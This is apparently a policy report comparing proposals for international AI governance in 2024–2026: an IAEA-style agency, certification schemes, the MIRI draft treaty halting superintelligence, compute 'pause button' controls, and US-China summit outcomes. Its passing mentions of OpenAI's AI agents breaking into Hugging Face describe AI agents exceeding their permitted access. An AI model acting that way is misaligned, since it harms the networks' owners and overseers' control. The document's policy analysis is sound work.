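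An AI agency would also have to inspect the strongest states, whereas the IAEA has mostly inspected weaker ones. The NPT doesn't require its five nuclear-armed members to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, although they may volunteer civilian sites. Inspections fall mainly on countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In AI, the countries most in need of inspection would be the two leaders, the United States and China.

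### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes the most detailed plan, which pairs an International AI Agency, corresponding to the IAEA, with a Secure Chips Agreement, corresponding to the NPT. The agency would set standards and monitor compliance, while the agreement would give countries a reason to care about its findings.

Like the IAEA, Belfield's proposed agency would have a duty to promote frontier AI as well as keep it safe, for instance by helping countries with skills and computing power. It would focus on training runs above a threshold of 10^26 operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few systems.

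National regulators would handle most of the oversight. A company would tell its government before it started a training run above the threshold, and might later have to submit a structured argument that the run was safe, as the builders of nuclear power stations do. In time the regulator could refuse permission for a run, or block the release of a model that failed its tests. The international agency would make these national rules consistent and check that governments applied them.

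Its checks would become more intrusive in stages. It could begin by comparing what companies promised in their safety policies with what they did. Remote monitoring of chips would come later, followed by visits to data centres. Belfield would restrict those visits to the largest clusters and perhaps to randomly chosen chips, because companies will fear exposing their trade secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for the same reason.

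The penalty for a country outside the system, or in breach of its rules, would be the loss of advanced chips. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of them to any state that the agency had not found compliant. If the state later complied, sales could resume. Belfield gives several reasons to think that this could work:

- The chips in question are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the ban would leave ordinary electronics alone.
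- Some steps in making them depend on a single company, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.
- The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could enforce the agreement.
- Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of who owns the chips. The countries that produce them also have a motive to act, since they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers with lax rules.

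An automatic trade penalty would improve on the IAEA's system, in which findings can wait years for the Security Council to act, but it would work only on countries that have to import their chips. Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries. He also concedes that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, as many countries resent the NPT, for allowing some countries a technology and denying it to others.

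China is the bigger difficulty. Belfield thinks that an agency including all the main AI powers would do most to stop countries from undercutting one another on safety. But he expects an agency of the United States and its allies, without China, because of hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger at existing chip controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could stop Britain and the United States from undercutting each other, but it could not tell them what Chinese laboratories were doing, which is what people worried about a race most want to know.

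The plan relied on national rules that existed when Belfield wrote it in September 2024, including an order by President Biden that required American companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The plan also assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power. Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if new algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that.

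### Certifying the regulator

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions whose laws and regulators met international standards for civilian AI. It would not need to inspect companies. According to Belfield, its models are the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering. The agency Belfield proposes would examine particular companies and data centres. Belfield describes the two approaches as points on a spectrum, since each could borrow from the other.

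States would enforce the certificates themselves by refusing to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues would also let states withhold specialised chips from those countries. This chip restriction makes their plan closer to Belfield's than Belfield's comparison suggests. Belfield sees the backing of a non-proliferation regime as a main difference between an IAEA for AI and a body modelled on the aviation agency.

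Governments would accept certification more readily than inspection, but a certificate's reliability depends on the regulator's honesty. A government could pass on the strength of excellent laws while secretly helping its own company break the rules. Certification therefore works better against careless developers and weak regulators than against a state that means to cheat.

The trade penalty would also be hard to enforce. Aviation authorities can see which airline a plane belongs to, but customs officers can hardly tell which goods involved an uncertified country's AI if most companies use AI somewhere in their design, accounting or customer service. Few governments would give up trade with the United States or China to impose the penalty.

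### An agency without inspectors, and a licence for access

In 2021, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. He returned to the subject with the British computer scientist Wendy Hall as the UN's Geneva dialogue opened. Both had served on the UN advisory body that first recommended the scientific panel. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which has almost the same name as Belfield's but much milder powers. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, train regulators and give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. Chesterman and Hall rule out licensing every model, and they mention neither inspections nor penalties.

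Most of the agency's influence would come from starting early. Chesterman and Hall argue that waiting for every country would mean paralysis, and that the United States and China should not be able to hold up the process. A coalition of willing states, scientists, civil society groups and companies could begin the work and gain legitimacy as it went. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as possible founders. The coalition could build on the existing network of national AI institutes, which already cooperate on how to test models.

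Chesterman and Hall defend starting without the United States and China by saying that the main conflict is between governments and private companies, and only secondarily between East and West. There is some truth in this, since private firms build nearly all the leading models. But governments regulate the companies in their own territory, and most of the important companies are in those two countries. The coalition could usefully train regulators in countries with few experts. If an American company refused to share its test results, the coalition would have no obvious way to respond, although Japan and South Korea would have some bargaining power because both supply parts of the chip industry.

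*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) calls for the European Union to take the lead. The organisation would deal only with catastrophes caused by highly autonomous AI or by people who misuse frontier systems. Bayer hopes this narrow mandate would let countries with different values agree, since they can oppose human extinction without first settling what counts as fair or offensive speech. States, industry, researchers and civil society would have equal representation, whereas only states are members of the IAEA.

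Bayer would control AI through the application programming interface (API), the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to an AI model. Providers would need a licence to offer an API. Licensed APIs might share a special internet address ending, ".aiapi", under ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names. Bayer argues that controlling this technical bottleneck would avoid the usual weakness of international law, which is that it has to coerce states.

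This would cover ordinary commercial use, and a provider that lost its licence would lose customers quickly. But it would miss some of the most worrying cases, such as a company that uses a new model only inside its own laboratory or a person who downloads a model and runs it on their own machines, because neither needs a public interface. Bayer also recognises that the organisation might be captured by the interests it is meant to oversee, and proposes transparency and oversight by civil society as protection. That protection would have to be strong, because industry would hold one of the four equal shares.

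China formally proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Huang's article proposes making it a treaty body with binding safety standards, compliance checks and a fund to transfer technology to poorer countries. States would first sign a general framework convention, then add protocols with stricter obligations as they came to agree on them. Military AI would need separate treaties. Huang admits that the IAEA's members often deadlock because their interests differ so much, and a body in which every state had an equal vote would have the same problem.

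| Proposal | Members | Powers | What triggers oversight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, with the NPT | Nearly all states | Audits and inspects nuclear material; promotes civilian use | Possession of nuclear material or facilities | Loss of nuclear trade and aid; sanctions if the Security Council agrees |
| Belfield | Probably American allies, without China at first | Sets standards, monitors companies and data centres, shares benefits | Training above 10^26 operations, rising over time | Loss of advanced chips |
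| Trager and colleagues | States that adopt the standards | Certifies national regulation of civilian AI | A country's laws or regulators fall short | Import bans, and possibly loss of chips |
| Chesterman and Hall | A coalition of willing states, with scientists, civil society and companies | Gathers evidence, supports standards, trains regulators | None named | None named |
| Bayer | States, industry, researchers and civil society, led by the EU | Licenses access to frontier models | Offering a frontier model through an API | Loss of the licence |

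Only Belfield's agency resembles the IAEA closely, so a government could back "an IAEA for AI" without having agreed to much.

### Is AI too intangible, and did the IAEA fail?

One common objection to a nuclear-style agency is that inspectors can find uranium but not software. Belfield replies that this confuses the finished AI model with the process of making it. If growth continued at the rate Belfield assumed, the largest training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, enough for a city of a million people, and would be hard to hide. Belfield compares training to enriching uranium in centrifuges, which is also a long industrial process that takes place before anyone has a weapon, so the authorities have time to notice it.

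The reply works for the largest training runs but not for finished models. Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen or published model can be copied without limit. Belfield acknowledged this in an earlier paper led by Girish Sastry. As Hatz reports, the paper warns that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. If an agency monitored only training, models would need strict security afterwards, which Belfield does call for. In 2024, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level needed to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees.

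The other objection is that the IAEA has "already failed". Belfield responds that most assessments judge it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and watching for breaches, and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Membership is weak evidence, because Iraq was a member while it was working on a bomb. The agency's response is stronger evidence, because it learned from Iraq and gained the power to look for undeclared sites. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons since 1970. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of that, but inspection also made cheating riskier.

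Whether this record is good enough depends on what an AI agency would have to prevent. The nuclear system has survived a handful of failures because other states can still deter a new nuclear state. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a global disaster, as some advocates of an agency fear, an inspectorate as effective as the IAEA would not be enough. For the more ordinary purposes of discouraging reckless development and reassuring governments about one another, the IAEA's record is encouraging.

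### Calls from the UN in late 2026

On 16 September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General, told AFP that the world should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Digital Journal published the interview in English as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Tonga's ambassador told reporters in August that the country had nominated A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat (United Nations, *Ivonne A-Baki, candidate for the position of UN Secretary-General*, 2026).

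A-Baki argued that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and that humanity's most urgent tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and regulate AI, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). A-Baki wanted work to begin at once and called an agreement between the United States and China essential. The interview contained no plan for an agency, a treaty or inspections. A-Baki may not have had the IAEA in mind, since the agency deals with civilian nuclear material, and nuclear-armed states have limited their arsenals mainly by negotiating with one another. A-Baki urged Presidents Trump and Xi to cooperate, and an agreement between them would resemble those negotiations more than the IAEA's work.

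Guterres was more specific in a speech to the Security Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common minimum standards for frontier systems, shared methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and an international framework with "credible and independent oversight". He cited nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies people trust because someone holds their makers to account. An AFP report of the same date, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), gives his deadline for the framework as one year. The IAEA's statute took almost three years to negotiate after Eisenhower's speech. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do nearly all of the negotiating.

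## A treaty that limits or halts the most advanced AI

Belfield's plan assumes that a regulator can tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, believe nobody can. They argue that developers, regulators and international standards bodies do not know how to give a superintelligence human values, so an inspector could confirm that a company had followed the rules and its system might still kill everyone.

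Two other MIRI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

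In November 2025, researchers published a fifteen-article draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They accept that governments are not ready to sign it, but want a text to be available in case that changes.

### The coalition and its limits on training

Article I commits members not to build superintelligence. Because nobody knows how close they could safely get, members also promise not to "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

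Article III puts the United States and China in charge, because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others continued, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The two would therefore start the coalition and press nearly every other state to join.

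They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others and would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

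Articles II, IV and V set the main numbers.

| Activity | Rule | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No oversight | Models of this size have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not pass the limit by accident |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs advance approval and monitoring | Shows the technical body how much ability a given amount of compute now buys |
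| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned | Slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned | Nobody can recall models already published, but states can stop major upgrades to them |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored site | Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one, and it would need two years to reach 10^24 operations |

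The cap of 10^24 is very strict. It is a hundredth of the level at which Belfield's agency would start to take notice, and about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low number because they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

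For a training run in the monitored range, a company would have to give the technical body access to its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could exempt safe projects, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, even from the cap.

### Chips and research

Article V gives members 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it into a declared site. They must then update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are.

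The article's deadline is earlier than the timetable in the paper's appendix allows. Under that timetable, clusters above 10,000 chips are expected to be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, while the smallest covered clusters would take two years. The delay matters less than it seems because relatively few sites hold the vast majority of AI chips.

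Articles VI and VII extend the monitoring to chip factories and to how owners use their chips. People could keep using existing AI models. If inspectors could not tell permitted use from banned training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The council could also cap yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile enough chips to quickly build superintelligence.

Article VIII restricts research, because better methods would let developers make stronger models without exceeding the cap. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish.

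Each country would penalise its own violators under Article IX. The United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this oversight manageable because they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development.

### Outsiders, violators and countries that leave

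Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries outside the treaty. Even between members, a sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent. Chips are useful for a few years, but a country that bought a factory's worth of equipment and then left the treaty could keep making them for much longer. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring.

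A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection on 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Baruch Plan failed partly over this kind of veto. To make up for the veto, the draft would give both governments all the technical body's information, forbid them to interfere with each other's spy satellites, and offer whistleblowers asylum.

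Penalties begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or there is no time for them, Article XII permits "protective actions" against both members and non-members. A state could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would have to explain the action publicly, stop once the threat had ended and take no territory. It would not need the council's permission beforehand, but the council would review the action afterwards. The paper cites as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

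Under Article XV, a country may leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it must give up or disable its covered chips and its chipmaking equipment. It remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence.

### When the halt would end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. A month earlier, an open letter on superintelligence had asked for scientific consensus. The treaty's fifteen articles include none of these conditions, so a government that signed would not know what would end its obligations.

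None of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* sets out a test for when the whole treaty has achieved its purpose. The paper recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the treaty to lapse would spend the last year preparing to race.

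The paper also proposes letting members leave on four months' notice, roughly the fastest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The short notice would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up. The 12 months in the MIRI draft are instead meant to give the remaining members time to disarm the one leaving.

A long halt may also become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. The rival gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats. The leader can use that time to notice and respond.

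In the model, however, both countries keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A country that cheated after two years of pause could catch up in 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible.

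Gan assumed the countries' gains and losses, so the months are only illustrative. But even the longer figure is far shorter than the pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the two powers pause from 2035 to 2040, and MIRI has decades in mind. The MIRI draft would partly address this by letting the council limit chip production and by restricting research into better chips. Both measures would slow the growth that shortens Gan's agreement.

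### A pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should build the means to halt advanced AI development before they need to use them. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" is a set of controls on chips, most of which come from earlier MIRI research.

One of the controls is offline licensing, in which a chip performs a set number of operations and then stops until a regulator or treaty body renews its licence. Renewal could normally be automatic, but in a crisis the authority would refuse it, and training would stop even on chips that companies already owned. The plan also includes counters that shut a chip down at a fixed limit, encryption that keeps a trained model locked until an oversight body releases the key, a global register of chip production, identity checks on cloud customers, and production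 quotas.

Some of this technology is not ready. Software for offline licensing could be available within a year, but a well-funded owner might tamper with it, and tamper-proof hardware would take several years. Limiting the connections between chips is already becoming less effective, because Google DeepMind has shown that developers can spread out training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

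Governments could agree to build a pause button even if they disagreed about the danger, but they would then have to agree on when to use it. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a threshold measured in computing operations, though they do not propose a number, and experts would revise it as algorithms improved.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once one exists, they argue, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Delay also allows chips to spread and gives states time to build secret sites. But their proposed route to a treaty begins with chip tracking, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. Someone who wants only the ability to halt development later could support most of those steps.

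### The case against a halt

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's cap, as they do the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 cap would achieve what once took about 8 × 10^25 operations. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own.

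They reply that the treaty restricts research as well as compute, starts with a low cap and lets the technical body lower it. They concede that some progress would still happen, and that the treaty might fail if a new kind of AI needed few chips. They also wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much AI research, so the draft concentrates on training and lets existing models keep running. Models have improved a great deal since then, as the UN panel's figures show, so a treaty signed now would probably need tighter control over how people use them.

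The research ban is the part most likely to affect ordinary science. Scher and colleagues call such bans "controversial and normally a bad idea", and admit that theirs may have to be fairly broad within AI. They expect little damage outside AI, because the draft exempts work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The line between exempt and banned research would be hard to draw. Google researchers first tested the transformer on translation, which would have looked like a specific application. Research on making AI chips also overlaps with research on making other chips.

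The paper's precedents include the American law that made nuclear-weapons data secret by default. Courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the MIRI draft to study how inspectors could enforce a ban, but it leaves open which research the ban should cover, so scientists can't yet know what they would be giving up.

Enforcement could also start a war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that protective actions are "escalatory" and want them only as a last resort. They argue that states would use force against such a threat anyway, and that written rules make the deterrent clearer and abuse less likely. This argument is reasonable when the target is a small country with one secret data centre. It is much less reassuring when the target is one of the two founders, because both are nuclear powers. Only members promise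 not to retaliate against a justified strike.

The draft's definitions increase the danger. It presumes that any unauthorised run above the cap is aimed at superintelligence, so a state could cite a model no larger than many from 2025 as grounds for an attack. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute whether that covers striking first. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race without a treaty might also lead to war, so the objection is stronger against Article XII than against the limits themselves.

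A halt would also have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and give authoritarian governments some opportunities. They reply that people would keep today's AI, and that a race could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They also reject the hope that AI could soon do the safety research itself, because the first systems capable of it might not be trustworthy.

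They do not estimate how much of the risk a halt would remove. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a similar gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that superintelligence is dangerous but argues "far less fully" that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments must adopt one now. If a halt removed most of a 10% risk of extinction, it would be worth very large economic losses. If it broke down after two or three years, as in Gan's example, governments would have accepted much of the economic loss for a short delay.

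## An agreement led by the United States and China

The MIRI draft puts the United States and China in charge of its treaty. Many people who would never support a halt also think those two countries should agree first and bring in the rest of the world later. Their main reason is that, according to the UN panel's figures, the two countries hold nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters, which leaves a tenth for the other 191 UN members. If the aim is to stop rivals from skimping on safety to get ahead, a deal between the two governments would cover nearly all the rivals who matter.

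Two governments can also negotiate faster than 193. The NPT began in much this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Smaller countries won some changes, and most of the world joined later.

Washington seems to be looking for a similar common interest in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, previewed an agenda in August 2026 that reportedly included keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, and China has made this openness central to its AI strategy. Keeping advanced AI out of private hands would require a bigger change from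 China than the NPT required from either superpower.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's proposals for an international body have become weaker. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues described an authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their release. Altman returned to the IAEA comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"* (Kalak, 2026) reports that the body he proposed would coordinate risk assessment and transparency in the development of powerful AI. Kalak's account mentions no inspectors, licences or penalties, so the body as described would lack the powers that distinguish the IAEA from a discussion forum.

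OpenAI gave more detail in May, as Trump travelled to Beijing. It wanted the United States to lead a global body that included China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses.

OpenAI would build on existing institutions. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global policy, proposed linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, with other countries' AI safety institutes, DigitalToday reports. A higher-level body would connect them, as the IAEA does for nuclear regulators. Lehane also wanted the US government to require tests before companies deploy their most powerful models. This requirement, under US law, was the only compulsory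 part of the plan. Neither report describes an international body with the power to enter a laboratory, block a model or punish a country.

Such a network would be fairly easy to start. Chesterman and Hall propose using much the same institutes, but starting without waiting for the United States and China. OpenAI's version has a political problem that theirs avoids. China would be joining a safety body built around an office of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips and which Beijing blames for holding back its AI industry.

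### Terms that China might accept

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, published an agenda for the two governments' AI talks in September 2026. It argues that the governments need a common interest but not mutual trust. In the center's view, the Chinese Communist Party fears any chaos that could threaten its rule. The party believes it controls its own AI companies, so it worries more that an American company under pressure from investors will rush out a model nobody can control. This is guesswork about a secretive leadership, but Xi has said publicly that AI must stay "always under human control".

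The think tank wanted American officials to begin with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and to let the Chinese ask questions. It then hoped for five results:

- a hotline for urgent warnings about AI safety
- a narrow, shared definition of a security threat serious enough to justify slowing AI development
- a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, with a date for its next meeting
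- a commitment to publish research on controlling AI and on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend
- a joint statement by the two presidents about the danger of losing control

The definition would be the hardest to agree on. Before the talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions that many observers took to be Beijing's. The first required the two sides to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. American officials say Chinese companies copy American models by training on their outputs, while China says American chip controls are meant to hold it back. Each government can call its complaint a security matter.

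CCTV's second condition was that the United States show that its rules bind its own companies, for instance by subjecting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress replies that Washington already treats American models more strictly than Chinese ones. The government took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI limit a release, but it has imposed no such limits on Chinese models that anyone can download. The reply is only partly convincing, because the licensing system behind those decisions is secret, so Beijing can't check how it works. The think tank itself wants the government to publish the rules.

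Publishing safety research would be easier, since one country could do it alone. If Chinese developers built American safety methods into the models they give away, people everywhere would benefit even if China published nothing in return. Companies may still resist, because methods for making a model follow instructions also make it a better product, so the line between safety research and trade secrets is unclear.

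The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, wants governments to decide in advance when to slow down, by identifying which kinds of automated AI research (AI systems developing better AI systems) pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It wrote its 23 recommendations in response to an open letter from AI company employees, which it found too vague about what "pacing" would involve.

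Two of the recommendations are international. IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants other countries with national AI institutes to do similar work together.

Several more of IFP's measures would fund the verification research that such guidelines need. CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to build prototypes, run test sites for AI hardware and construct a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its help. None of these measures commits anyone to slow down, and IFP chose ones that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

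The same report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which IFP says would give the United States more time and leverage. China would therefore be writing safety guidelines with a government that was trying to pull further ahead of it.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI progress, to get a mutual deal.

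China has a reason to sign only if the deal is better than its chances in the race. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both countries stop. The American lead, along with any military or economic advantage it brings, would then be preserved for as long as the agreement lasts. If China keeps racing, it may lose, but it may also overtake the United States. Washington could improve the deal by letting China catch up before both countries stop. It could also threaten to worsen China's chances in the race by throttling its access to chips and rented computing power.

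Much of the throttling has already happened, however. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy is the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In November the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s while the country builds its own chips, which Bessent thinks are "many years behind". If he is right, further restrictions would still hurt China. But the United States may get more by offering to loosen the existing ones, though that would be politically harder.

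Threats may also confirm China's suspicion that arms control is for the losing side. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing about how slowly the United States and the Soviet Union learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons after 1962. The columnist's Chinese counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

### What the 2026 summits produced

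Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. They had one earlier agreement to build on. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

| Meeting | Result on AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | No agreement, but discussion of a hotline and an official dialogue | Whether either would be set up |
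| Washington, 23–25 September | An AI Dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents count, and who staffs the channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Support for "minimum guardrails" and for human involvement in military decisions | What the guardrails are, and how either side would check |

At the time of the May visit, the governments discussed a no-blame hotline, and China proposed a dialogue led by Bessent and its vice finance minister, Liao Min. Progress was slow after that. On 8 September, Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks later that month, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On the eve of the Washington summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. Campbell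 (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought that a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but that the leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

Xinhua's official Chinese account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the AI Dialogue and the incident channel seventh. The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session in November. The list includes two of the five results the Center for American Progress had hoped for, the hotline and, in a weaker form, the regular meetings. It leaves out the other three, which were a definition of a security threat, a commitment to publish safety research and a statement about losing control of AI.

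The governments didn't quite agree on a name either. The White House said the leaders had settled on "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's list still calls the talks an AI Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

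Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, criticised both governments and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action. That fairly describes the summit, but the incident channel could still matter. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent this, but only if Chinese officials took the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

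Bessent gave more details of the plans on 10 November. The dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the November session was still due, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

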